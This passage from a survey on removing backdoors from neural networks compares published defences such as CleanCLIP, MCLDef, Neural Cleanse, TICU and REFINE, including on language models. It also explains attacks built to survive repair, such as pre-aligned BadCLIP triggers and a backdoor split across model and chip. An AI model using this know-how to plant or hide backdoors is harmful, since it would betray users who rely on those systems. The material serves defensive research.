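| ASR | 98.66% | 99.10% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the prompt | 91.04% | 81.72% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, without it | 72.03% | 65.40% |

In a variant where the attacker wants any wrong answer, the model still misclassified 86.72% of triggered images, down from 94.88%.

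Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the double condition. The defender's images had no prompt, so the backdoor stayed inactive throughout the repair. That is plausible, but two features of the test also made the backdoor harder for NAD to remove. The teacher was trained for only five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and a rate ten times higher had left the backdoor intact in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The attacker had also used the same 50,000 images to preserve the model's normal behaviour, so the model had little left to learn from them. A fairer test would use fresh images and a teacher trained for longer and at a higher learning rate, and would put a trained prompt around the images during the repair.

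The second attack, from *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), splits the backdoor between the model and the specialised chip it will run on. The attacker builds the chip and edits the model so that one to three neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger. The model does nothing with that signal, and on an ordinary computer it gives the target label for at most 0.6% of triggered images. The attacker's chip monitors those neurons and raises the target label's score when they fire.

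Amgain and colleagues tried fine-tuning, fine-pruning, pruning by channel Lipschitzness, and fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that carried the real trigger. The version with one altered neuron kept an ASR of 100% in every case, and the ASR of the version with three never fell below 89.5%. Even training with the real trigger did not help, because the model already classified triggered images correctly, so fine-tuning had no errors to correct.

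They did not report testing NAD among these repairs, but it would probably face the same difficulty. The teacher is a copy of the suspect model and starts with the same altered neurons. If those neurons behave alike in teacher and student on clean images, matching the attention maps provides no training signal to change those neurons. A defender who examined only the software also could not see anything wrong, because the ASR there is already close to zero. BadBone, by contrast, leaves the whole backdoor in the model, where a repair that used the right inputs might find it.

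## Contrastive learning as a repair method

Contrastive learning compares a network's representations of different inputs, whereas neural attention distillation compares two networks on the same clean image. A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers a network computes for an input before it gives an answer. Contrastive learning trains the network to make these representations similar for inputs that belong together and different for inputs that do not. The representations of triggered images often form their own cluster. If a defender could move each one back to the representation of its clean original, the last layer would classify the image correctly.

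### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive methods use some version of a loss known as InfoNCE. For item i in a batch of N matching pairs, it is

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity between item i and the partner of item j, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over all N partners, and the temperature τ sets how much a difference in similarity counts.

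Suppose a batch contains photographs of a banana, a car and a dog, each with its caption. With invented similarities and τ = 0.5, the calculation for the banana photograph is:

| Caption | Similarity | exp(s/0.5) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.8 | 4.95 | 61.9% |
| Car | 0.3 | 1.82 | 22.8% |
| Dog | 0.1 | 1.22 | 15.3% |

The loss is −log 0.619 = 0.479. Training lowers it by raising the photograph's similarity to the banana caption and reducing its similarity to the other two, especially the car caption, which is the closer of the two. At a temperature of 0.1, the banana caption's share would be 99.2% and the loss only 0.008, so the network would learn little more from this photograph.

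CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, learned in this way from 400 million captioned images. It has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify an image, a user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. An attacker can exploit the same training by putting a sticker on the dog photograph and captioning it as a banana, since the loss then pulls the embeddings of the image and the caption together. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found that 75 such pairs among three million gave an ASR of 95.26%.

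Defenders use contrastive losses to repair both ordinary classifiers and CLIP. An ordinary classifier learned its backdoor from labels, so a contrastive loss gives it a new kind of training signal. CLIP learned its backdoor through a contrastive loss, so repeating that loss on clean image-text pairs is much like plain fine-tuning and has the same weakness. A repair for CLIP therefore has to add something beyond the original loss.

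### Moving triggered images back to their classes

In *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) plotted the features of five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. In the three networks where the attacker had altered the labels, the cluster of triggered images contained ten smaller groups, one for each true class. The features of these networks evidently still reflected each image's true class, even though the trigger determined the output.

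Their method, MCLDef, starts by reconstructing a trigger, using a procedure that the next section explains. It assumes that the defender has already identified the target label. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to the clean images, freezes one copy of the backdoored network for reference and trains another. For each clean image x and its triggered copy x̂, MCLDef computes three feature vectors:

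- z, the features of x̂ in the network under repair
- z_cle, the features of x in the frozen network
- z_poi, the features of x̂ in the frozen network

It then pulls z towards z_cle and pushes it away from z_poi:

L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z_cle)/τ) / (exp(sim(z, z_cle)/τ) + exp(sim(z, z_poi)/τ)) ]

This loss is InfoNCE with a single negative example. Clean images provide only z_cle, so the method needs a trigger before it can start.

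At the start the two networks are identical, so z equals z_poi. If z_cle and z_poi have a similarity of 0.2 and τ is 0.5, the value Yue and colleagues used, the loss is 1.78. Moving z onto z_cle reduces it to 0.184. A z with a similarity of 0.9 to z_cle and 0 to z_poi gives an even lower loss, 0.153, so training can move the features past the position the last layer was trained on. The published loss doesn't directly correct this because it has no term for how the repaired network classifies clean images.

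Yue and colleagues tested MCLDef with 5% of the training data on the same kind of small network that Li and colleagues had used for attention distillation. They also ran it with the attacker's real trigger, to see how much depends on the reconstruction. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR:

| Attack | Before repair | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.01% / 99.64% | 82.19% / 2.22% | 83.24% / 0.66% |
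| Trojan | 82.84% / 99.38% | 82.04% / 2.62% | 83.43% / 0.37% |
| Blended | 84.20% / 98.98% | 83.98% / 2.12% | 83.97% / 1.16% |
| Clean-label | 86.44% / 95.47% | 83.97% / 0.24% | 85.24% / 0.02% |
| SIG | 84.64% / 99.03% | 73.81% / 3.56% | 81.92% / 0% |

On the first four attacks, the method removed nearly all of the backdoor and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. On SIG, it lowered accuracy by almost 11 points. The drop was under three points when the method used the real trigger instead of a reconstructed one, so most of the drop came from poor reconstruction of the trigger.

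SIG is only one row in the comparison, but it may be typical of hard cases. Yue and colleagues used a faint 3×3-pixel patch for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 instead of the usual full-image overlay, so SIG was the only trigger in the comparison that covered the whole image. When they trained the backdoored models on randomly cropped and flipped images, MCLDef did worse on SIG than much simpler methods. It cut accuracy from 91.06% to 73.27% and left an ASR of 7.92%, whereas plain fine-tuning left accuracy at 82.86% and ASR at 2.59%.

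When the clean data was increased to 20% of the training set, MCLDef became less accurate while the other defences improved, although MCLDef still had the lowest ASR. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to pushing z away from z_poi, which distorts the ordinary clusters as training goes on. They added a final stage that only pulls z towards z_cle, and accuracy improved. They recommend this version, MCLDef+, to defenders with more than about 10% of the data.

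### Clean and triggered sentences

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) presents a method for language models that drops the push altogether. The method is meant to avoid a side effect of gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the attacker's label less likely on triggered inputs. In a classifier with four news topics, lowering the probability of the attacker's topic raises the combined probability of the other three. The trigger may then produce a different wrong topic, in which case the attack success rate (ASR) is low even though the trigger still causes errors.

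Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU) adds a trigger to a clean sentence x to make x^t, and trains the model to treat the two alike:

L = CE(f(x), y) + λ_pred [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ_rep [1 − cos(h(x), h(x^t))] + λ_reg ‖θ − θ_t‖²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on clean text. The second uses the KL divergence between p and q, the model's predicted probabilities for x and x^t, which is zero when p and q are identical. The third aligns the hidden representations h, and the last keeps the weights θ close to the backdoored weights θ_t. The loss is only loosely "contrastive", because it has matching pairs but no mismatched ones. Without the classification term, a model could minimize the second and third terms by giving every sentence the same representation.

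Chapagain and colleagues tested five models on three classification tasks and three attacks, making 45 combinations. Their main measure is triggered accuracy, the share of triggered texts that get the right label, and they compare it with that of a model trained from scratch on clean data. These are the results for Qwen2 7B on film reviews and on social media posts that may contain hate speech:

| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after | Triggered accuracy, repaired | Triggered accuracy, retrained |
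|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, rare word | 95.72% → 94.78% | 86.40% → 7.68% | 94.07% | 95.61% |
| Reviews, phrase | 96.16% → 95.00% | 99.34% → 6.36% | 93.74% | 94.01% |
| Reviews, sentence structure | 95.72% → 94.89% | 97.15% → 16.61% | 78.20% | 77.65% |
| Posts, rare word | 92.72% → 94.37% | 71.68% → 7.32% | 94.57% | 94.53% |
| Posts, phrase | 94.93% → 94.41% | 98.31% → 12.07% | 92.60% | 94.45% |
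| Posts, sentence structure | 94.61% → 94.53% | 99.84% → 56.96% | 70.95% | 74.00% |

Much of the 56.96% ASR in the last row is probably ordinary error rather than an effect of the backdoor. The retrained model classifies only 74% of the posts in that row correctly. A program inserts this trigger by rewriting the whole text in an unusual sentence structure, and the rewriting itself seems to confuse the classifier. Ordinary error may also explain much of the ASR in the group's earlier pruning experiments with a sentence-structure trigger.

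The method failed badly with Mistral 7B on news topics, where the repaired model labelled 46.80% of the restructured articles correctly, compared with 78.50% for the retrained one. Overall, TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations. Some of its largest advantages were over methods whose results varied widely between runs. On film reviews with LLaMA-2, for instance, TICU ended 0.36 points from the retrained model and the competing method 12.10, but the competing method's result had a standard deviation of 14 points across three runs.

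When Chapagain and colleagues deleted the term that keeps the weights close to their backdoored values, the ASR rose, in one case from 9.33% to 40.93%. They credit the term with stabilising the training. This result is hard to reconcile with the work on fine-tuning, where moving the weights further from those values helped to remove a backdoor. Distance may matter most to a defender without triggered examples, who has no better way of disturbing the backdoor.

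TICU's main limitation is that the defender needs the poisoned training data. It estimates the trigger by clustering that data and looking for words, phrases or structures that are unusually common in the suspicious cluster. Someone with only the finished model would have to reconstruct the trigger another way. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how mistakes in the estimate affect the repair.

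### CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP needs no trigger. Bansal and colleagues fine-tune the suspect model on clean image–text pairs with two losses:

L_CleanCLIP = λ₁ L_CLIP + λ₂ L_SS

L_CLIP is CLIP's original training loss. It applies InfoNCE in both directions, from each image to the captions and from each caption to the images. L_SS is a self-supervised loss, which needs no labels. It applies InfoNCE to images and captions separately, pulling each image or caption towards a randomly altered copy of itself and away from the altered copies of the others.

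The backdoor links a sticker in the picture to a word in the caption. The within-image loss uses no captions, so this link does nothing to reduce it. The network reduces the loss by producing embeddings that reflect the rest of the picture, which let it tell one image from the others in the batch.

Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models on three million captioned images, of which 1,500 carried a trigger for the target "banana". They repaired them with 100,000 clean pairs and measured zero-shot accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The averages over four attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet and a clean-label attack) separate the effects of the two losses:

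| Fine-tuning loss | Zero-shot accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.9% | 95.5% |
| L_CLIP alone | 18.2% | 91.7% |
| L_SS alone | 12.6% | 0.6% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.5% | 7.9% |

The original loss alone keeps the model accurate but leaves the backdoor in place. The within-medium loss alone removes the backdoor but reduces accuracy by a third, because it doesn't keep pictures aligned with their captions. Using both removes most of the backdoor and lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the poisoned model, a picture and its copy with a Blended trigger had an average cosine similarity of only 0.19. CleanCLIP raised it to about 0.72, close to the 0.80 of a CLIP model trained without poisoned data.

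These models are weak, with under 20% accuracy. In a more realistic test, Bansal and colleagues took the public CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs, planted a BadNets backdoor by fine-tuning it, and repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs. The ASR fell from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

CleanCLIP works on a model that has already finished training and does no filtering, though some later accounts describe it differently. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) presents it as a filter that finds pairs with suspiciously high similarity during pre-training and gives them less weight. Bansal and colleagues also tried training with both losses from the start on the poisoned data, and the ASR stayed between 88% and 99% for three of the four attacks. The combination repairs a backdoor but does not reliably prevent one, presumably because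 the poisoned captions keep reinforcing the link.

### Paired data and lost alignment

CleanCLIP needs far more clean data than the repairs for small classifiers. Its 100,000 pairs are 40 times the 2,500 images that a defender of a CIFAR-10 network typically has. The BadNets model still had an ASR of 53.00% with 10,000 pairs and 50.32% with 50,000. Blended and WaNet were easier to remove, with ASRs below 6% even with 10,000 pairs. Accuracy hardly changed with the amount of data, so a defender could not tell from it that they had too few pairs.

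The pairs should also resemble those the model was trained on. When Bansal and colleagues replaced them with 100,000 pairs from two other collections, average ASRs were still low, at 9.76% and 6.92%, but accuracy fell from 18.9% to about 15.1%. They call this decrease slight, though it is a fifth of the model's correct answers. They attribute the drop to the difference between the datasets, but these runs also used 50 times the usual learning rate and eight times the usual weight on the within-medium loss. Either change could have left images and captions less well aligned.

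A defender with labelled images does not need paired data. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned only the image encoder, using ordinary classification on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures. The ASR dropped to nearly zero and accuracy rose to about 41%. Plain fine-tuning may work here because the model began with many mistakes to correct, unlike the accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers on which it often fails. However, the result is a classifier for one list of classes. Nothing in this training keeps the image encoder matched to the text encoder, so the model may no longer work with captions.

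Contrastive models trained on images alone face a similar trade-off. In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that repairing such an encoder after training tends to damage its utility, so they intervene during training. They look for unusually tight clusters of embeddings, which are likely to be poisoned images, and fine-tune the encoder to spread them apart. With three training methods on CIFAR-10, this left attack success rates of 1.5% to 2.5% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. A combination of filtering, retraining and pruning by channel Lipschitzness left rates of 13.1% to 27.7% and lowered accuracy by up to five points. Their approach requires control of training, which the buyer of a finished model does not have.

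### Backdoors that survive CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP's success depends on the loss used to train the model. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained models on three million and six million image-text pairs with several losses, then tried to repair them, in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*. Losses that gave better zero-shot accuracy also tended to make backdoors harder to remove. With those losses, CleanCLIP did not work even after an extensive search for better settings.

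This is a problem for the method, because people want to use the more accurate models. In the 400-million-pair test, CleanCLIP did cut the ASR to 17% in a much more accurate model, but that backdoor came from a short round of fine-tuning at the end. Verma and colleagues studied backdoors learned during the main training, so their result is probably the better guide to a model whose original data contained poison.

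Attackers can also choose a trigger that does not conflict with clean data. When fine-tuning a poisoned CLIP model on real pictures of bananas removes the backdoor, it does so because those pictures conflict with what the model learned about bananas from the poisoned ones. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) try to remove this conflict in *BadCLIP*. They start with a clean CLIP model and adjust the pixels of a patch until pictures containing it have embeddings close to those of banana captions and real banana photographs. They then train the backdoor into the model.

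Because triggered pictures already lie near the target, the attack needs only small changes to the weights. Later fine-tuning on real bananas is also unlikely to move the triggered pictures away. Liang and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning defences, the attack's ASR is 45.3 points higher than that of earlier attacks. In their main setting, the attacker has the model's weights and training data, but an attacker could also use the same patch to poison a dataset that a victim downloads.

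A patch that CLIP strongly associates with bananas may partly fool even an unpoisoned model. Some of the attack success rate (ASR) left after a repair could therefore come from a general weakness of CLIP, which removing the backdoor would not fix. Subtracting the patch's ASR on a clean model from its ASR on the repaired model would show how much is due to the backdoor.

*BadCLIP++* (2026) extends the idea with small triggers resembling QR codes. In tests across five model architectures, eleven datasets and nineteen defences, it reached a near-perfect ASR with 0.3% of the data poisoned and no loss of clean accuracy. The paper also proves, under its assumptions, that clean fine-tuning and the backdoor's own training push the weights in similar directions, in which case more clean fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor.

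### Tuning only the prompts

Several newer repairs leave CLIP's weights unchanged. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning the whole model gives only marginal protection against the latest attacks and often lowers accuracy, especially when clean data is scarce. They learn a separate prompt for each class to replace a fixed caption such as "a photo of a banana". These prompts have far fewer parameters than the whole model, so a small dataset is less likely to distort them.

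Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, put the prompts on the image side, as learned vectors that feed into several layers of the image encoder and make up 0.27% of the model's parameters. They attribute CLIP's vulnerability to the many features it encodes that are irrelevant to the task, which a trigger can easily alter. They train the prompts with an ordinary classification loss and a second loss that pushes away the features in the deeper layers, so that only those useful for classification remain. Using a few labelled examples per class, they reduced the ASR on ImageNet from 89.70% to 2.76% against the strongest attacks they tried.

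The defence achieves a low ASR but makes the model less general. CLIP is useful partly because it encodes information that can serve new tasks, and this defence deliberately suppresses whatever does not help with the chosen classes. Measuring accuracy on those classes would not reveal the loss, so a fair test of utility would include tasks outside them, such as searching a photo library by description.

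Prompt tuning also leaves the backdoor in the weights. Anyone who removes the prompts, or learns new ones for another task without the defence, has the original backdoored model again. The defence could itself set off an attack like Yang and colleagues' BadBone, which needs a trained prompt to work. BadBone's prompts were borders of pixels, so prompts that are vectors inside the encoder might not set it off, but a defender should check before relying on them. For users who need clean weights, researchers are still working on full fine-tuning, most recently Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) in *Perturb and Recover*.

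## Trigger inversion: reconstructing the trigger and training against it

A defender who had the trigger could add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain the model on them. These examples, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, would give the backdoor's neurons a gradient. Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger from the model itself, by searching for a small change to the input that makes the model assign every image to the same class. MCLDef, the contrastive method, gets its reconstructed trigger this way. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the standard procedure, and most later methods modify it.

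### Searching for the smallest patch

To make a normal classifier call every picture a ship, someone would have to change a large part of each picture. If "ship" is the target label of a backdoor, the trigger alone is enough, and attackers usually keep triggers small. The smallest change that works for the target class should therefore be much smaller than for any other class. The defender doesn't know the target, so Neural Cleanse tries every class:

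1. Pick a class y_t and treat it as the possible target.
2. Search for the smallest patch that sends clean images of all other classes to y_t.
3. Repeat for every class and record the size of each patch.
4. Flag any class whose patch is unusually small.
5. Put that patch on clean images, keep their correct labels, and retrain the model.

The patch consists of a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

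x′_ijc = (1 − m_ij) x_ijc + m_ij Δ_ijc

Here i and j give the position in the image and c the colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. The search then solves

min_{m,Δ} ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images, where f is the network, ℓ the classification loss and |m| the sum of the mask's entries. A solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels has a size of 16. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes only the mask and the pattern. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the patch gets as small as it can while still sending over 99% of the images to y_t.

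Gradient search can find a trigger partly because it doesn't have to recover the exact pattern. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes evidence that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around inputs that contain the trigger. When it does, patterns close to the real trigger also work.

The two-neuron network from the section on fine-tuning shows what such a search tends to find. Its score for "stop sign" was 4A − 10B, with B = ReLU(2x₂ − 1), and x₂ was 1 when the sign had the attacker's sticker. If x₂ can also take values between 0 and 1, representing a partly transparent sticker, the answer changes to "speed limit" as soon as x₂ passes 0.7. A search that penalises size might therefore settle on a sticker of 75% strength, which scores −1. The search has to start above 0.5, because below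 that B is zero and gives no gradient.

### The outlier test

Suppose a ten-class model gives masks of size 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 98, 102, 97, 103 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 9, 4, 1, 6, 11, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 79, and their median is 4. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which is comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The last class has an anomaly index of 79 / 5.93 = 13.3, far above the limit of 2. The class with a mask of 90 has an index of 1.5. Large masks don't count as suspicious, whatever their index.

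The median is useful here because one or two extreme values hardly affect it, but it stops helping when the attacker has planted backdoors for many classes. If five masks had a size of 20 and five a size of 100, the median would be 60, every distance would be 40, and every class would score 0.67. In practice, fewer backdoors were enough to make the test fail. Wang and colleagues could detect backdoors only when at most three of the ten digits had them, and on a 43-class traffic-sign network detection became very difficult with more than eight affected classes.

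When the backdoor had a single target class, the test detected all six backdoored networks. Each had an anomaly index above 3, while the six matching clean networks stayed below 2. The test also flagged some classes that were not backdoor targets, including 23 in a face recogniser covering 1,283 people.

The search is slow when there are many classes. For that face recogniser, it took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours in all. Stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison, cut the total to 1.3 hours. On face recognisers with 2,622 people, the full search could take up to 17 days.

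### Retraining on the reconstructed trigger

Wang and colleagues then retrained each network for one pass over 10% of the original training data, with the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the images. (One face recogniser had so little data that they used all of it.) For comparison, they repeated this with the attacker's real trigger and with clean images only. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR:

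| Network | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.54% / 99.90% | 97.69% / 0.57% | 97.77% / 0.29% | 97.38% / 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 96.51% / 97.40% | 92.91% / 0.14% | 90.06% / 0.19% | 92.02% / 95.69% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.50% / 97.20% | 97.90% / 6.70% | 97.90% / 0% | 97.80% / 95.10% |
| Faces, 65 people | 95.69% / 97.03% | 97.38% / 6.09% | 97.38% / 1.41% | 97.69% / 93.30% |
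| Trojan attack, square | 70.80% / 99.90% | 79.20% / 3.70% | 79.60% / 0% | 79.50% / 10.91% |
| Trojan attack, watermark | 71.40% / 97.60% | 78.80% / 0% | 79.60% / 0% | 79.50% / 0% |

In the first four networks, which had BadNets backdoors, retraining on clean images alone had almost no effect on the backdoor, but retraining on images stamped with the reconstructed trigger removed nearly all of it. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, in the traffic-sign network. That network lost 4.5 points when retrained on clean images alone, so the stamped images probably didn't cause the loss. The two Trojan networks became more accurate because the attack had reduced their accuracy.

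The method has performed worse in later tests. In the CIFAR-10 case from Zhu and colleagues mentioned earlier, it removed a BadNets backdoor but reduced the network's accuracy by more than a third.

The reconstructed triggers also differed from the real ones. In the 65-person face recogniser, the real trigger's size was 576 and the reconstruction's was 171. For the Trojan square, the sizes were 3,481 and 311, and the reconstruction appeared in a different part of the image. This mismatch can mislead the defender. In the two-neuron network, retraining on the 75% sticker finally gives B's outgoing weight a gradient, and the weight starts to fall from 10. If training stopped when it reached 6, the 75% sticker would score 1 and the network would correctly output "stop sign", but the real sticker would still score −2 and the attack would still work.

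Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they tried pruning instead of retraining, deleting the neurons that reacted most to the reconstructed trigger. With 30% of the neurons removed from the Trojan square network, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the real one still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender, who can measure only the reconstructed trigger's success rate, would have thought the repair had nearly succeeded. On the BadNets networks, pruning the last convolutional layer this way brought the ASR below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

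### Triggers that the search misses

Neural Cleanse assumes one small, fixed patch that works on every image. An attacker can violate each part of that assumption.

Large triggers are harder to detect because their masks are also large, so the target class stands out less. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs, the target class stopped standing out once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. The limit was 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for the 1,283-person face recogniser, since the masks of untargeted classes tend to be bigger when there are more classes. Even faint blended triggers have large masks. A 20% overlay on an image of 32 by 32 pixels has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, compared with 16 for a small patch.

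Input-specific triggers such as WaNet, and triggers that change an image's style or colours, have no single pattern to find because the pixel changes depend on the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods looking for a static input pattern fail to detect these feature-level triggers.

Other variations mainly make the search longer. If a trigger works only on pictures of one class, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which for 43 traffic signs means 1,806 searches instead of 43. An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same target. With nine white squares in different positions, one round of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one, but three rounds reduced the ASR of all nine to below 5%. When all 43 classes had their own backdoor, the outlier test failed because none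 stood out, but the search still worked, and retraining against all the reconstructed triggers lowered the average ASR to 2.83%.

The opposite error is finding a trigger that nobody planted. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives the example of a clean face dataset in which one person always wears a unique pair of glasses. A network trained on it may identify anyone in those glasses as that person. The glasses then work just like a planted trigger, and a search based only on the network's behaviour cannot distinguish the two. In the original Neural Cleanse tests, retraining against such a false alarm lowered accuracy by less than one point. The greater danger is that the defender removes the natural trigger, finds that it no longer works, and leaves the planted one in place.

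### Wider searches

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, let the search choose the kind of change as well as the patch. They write a triggered image as

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

where t is the pattern, φ converts the image into some other representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Another φ might separate out the colours or the shapes, so that a filter or a warp becomes a small, fixed patch in the new representation. UNICORN uses two small neural networks for φ and φ⁻¹ and trains them together with the mask and pattern.

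This much freedom could produce changes that fool any classifier, so UNICORN adds constraints. Converting an image to the new representation and back must nearly reproduce it, the mask may cover at most 10% of that representation, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. For the last constraint, UNICORN takes a small share of the network's activations from a triggered image and the rest from an unrelated clean image. If the network still gives the target label, that small share probably carries the backdoor. Without this constraint, the reconstructed triggers' average success rate fell from 94.25% to 64.56% in one set of tests.

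With ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed triggers had these success rates:

| Real trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blended | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| Kelvin photo filter | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| BPP (fewer colours) | 55.83% | 99.33% |

These figures show that UNICORN finds changes that control the model, but not that the changes match the attacker's or that retraining on them would remove the backdoor.

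BTI-DBF, by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, begins with the features the network uses for ordinary classification. It looks for a mask m over the features g(x) that solves

min_m L(f_L(g(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(f_L(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

where f_L is the last part of the network, L the loss and y the correct label. The features that m keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the ones it leaves out should be useless for that. BTI-DBF then searches for a change to the image that barely affects the useful features and greatly affects the others. The defender can retrain on the changed images with their correct labels, or use them to train a filter that cleans incoming images.

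*BAN* (2024) found a flaw in the first step. The formula doesn't limit the size of the mask m, so a mask of all ones satisfies both terms. It keeps every feature, which gives good classification, and the left-out features are all zero, which gives bad classification, so there are no left-out features in which to look for the backdoor. *BAN* replaces this step with its own version, and the repaired method succeeded where the original had failed.

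### Giving up on reconstruction

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested three inversion methods as filters that remove the reconstructed trigger from each image before it reaches the model. Their own defence, also called REFINE, does not reconstruct a trigger. The table gives the ASR with each defence in place. "ImageNet" here is a subset with 50 classes.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | REFINE |
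|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 37.40% | 22.96% | 5.60% | 0.78% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 100% | 89.47% | 53.46% | 61.52% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 99.97% | 6.24% | 6.67% | 4.37% | 0.97% |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 99.55% | 61.93% | 88.90% | 6.17% | 1.81% |
| ImageNet, Blended | 98.93% | 96.90% | 98.00% | 97.67% | 1.11% |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 98.81% | 91.80% | 94.86% | 92.17% | 1.36% |

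BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well, but its reconstruction of the Blended trigger looked quite different from the real one. Chen and colleagues add that inversion often finds "pseudo-triggers", which work because any neural network is sensitive to carefully chosen noise. A filter trained on one of these can damage an image's ordinary content and leave the real trigger intact. Retraining the model on the same reconstructions might have given different results from filtering, though a wrong trigger would be a poor starting point for either method.

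They also explain why filters designed without knowledge of the trigger tend to fail. A mild filter leaves the network's features nearly unchanged, and they prove that its outputs then cannot change much either, so a triggered image keeps the attacker's label. A strong filter disrupts the trigger, but also the rest of the image.

REFINE gets round this by changing what the outputs mean. It shuffles the labels, so that the model's "ship" output might now stand for "dog". It then trains a second network to redraw each incoming picture so that the unchanged model gives the right answer under the new labels. In this example, it must redraw a picture of a dog so that the model classifies it as a ship. The redrawing is so drastic that it usually destroys the trigger. The defender needs only unlabelled images, since the suspect model's answers to clean images serve as labels. When Chen and colleagues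 left out the shuffling, the ASR stayed above 60% for six of seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

The full method brought the ASR below 3% in all 14 tests. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3 points. Chen and colleagues write that accuracy improved on ImageNet, but in their table it fell for four of the seven attacks, by as much as 4.53 points. REFINE leaves the backdoor in the model, as do the prompt-tuning repairs for CLIP.

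### Other inputs that reach the same backdoor

Even training against an exact copy of the trigger may not fully remove the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) retrained backdoored models on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger. For three of the four attacks, the trigger's ASR fell to about the level of random guessing. But other changes to the images still produced the target label.

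To find these changes, they first measured what the trigger does inside the network. They averaged the features of clean images and of triggered images, and took the direction from one average to the other, d. When they moved the features of clean images along d in a BadNets model, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% before the features had gone two thirds of the way. They then searched for a small change to each image that maximises

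J(x) = −CE(f(x), y_t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

where φ(x) are the features and CE is the classification loss for the target label y_t. The first term favours any change that produces the target label. The second favours changes that move the features in the same direction as the trigger does.

These alternative triggers also survived other defences. On CIFAR-10, neural attention distillation reduced the original triggers' ASR to between 8% and 10%, but the alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 85% of images. After *BAN*'s own repair method, the original triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images and the alternative triggers on 74% to 87%. Retraining on the alternative triggers didn't help much either. For BadNets, WaNet and Blended on CIFAR-10, a new search on the retrained model succeeded on at least 95% of images without changing any pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

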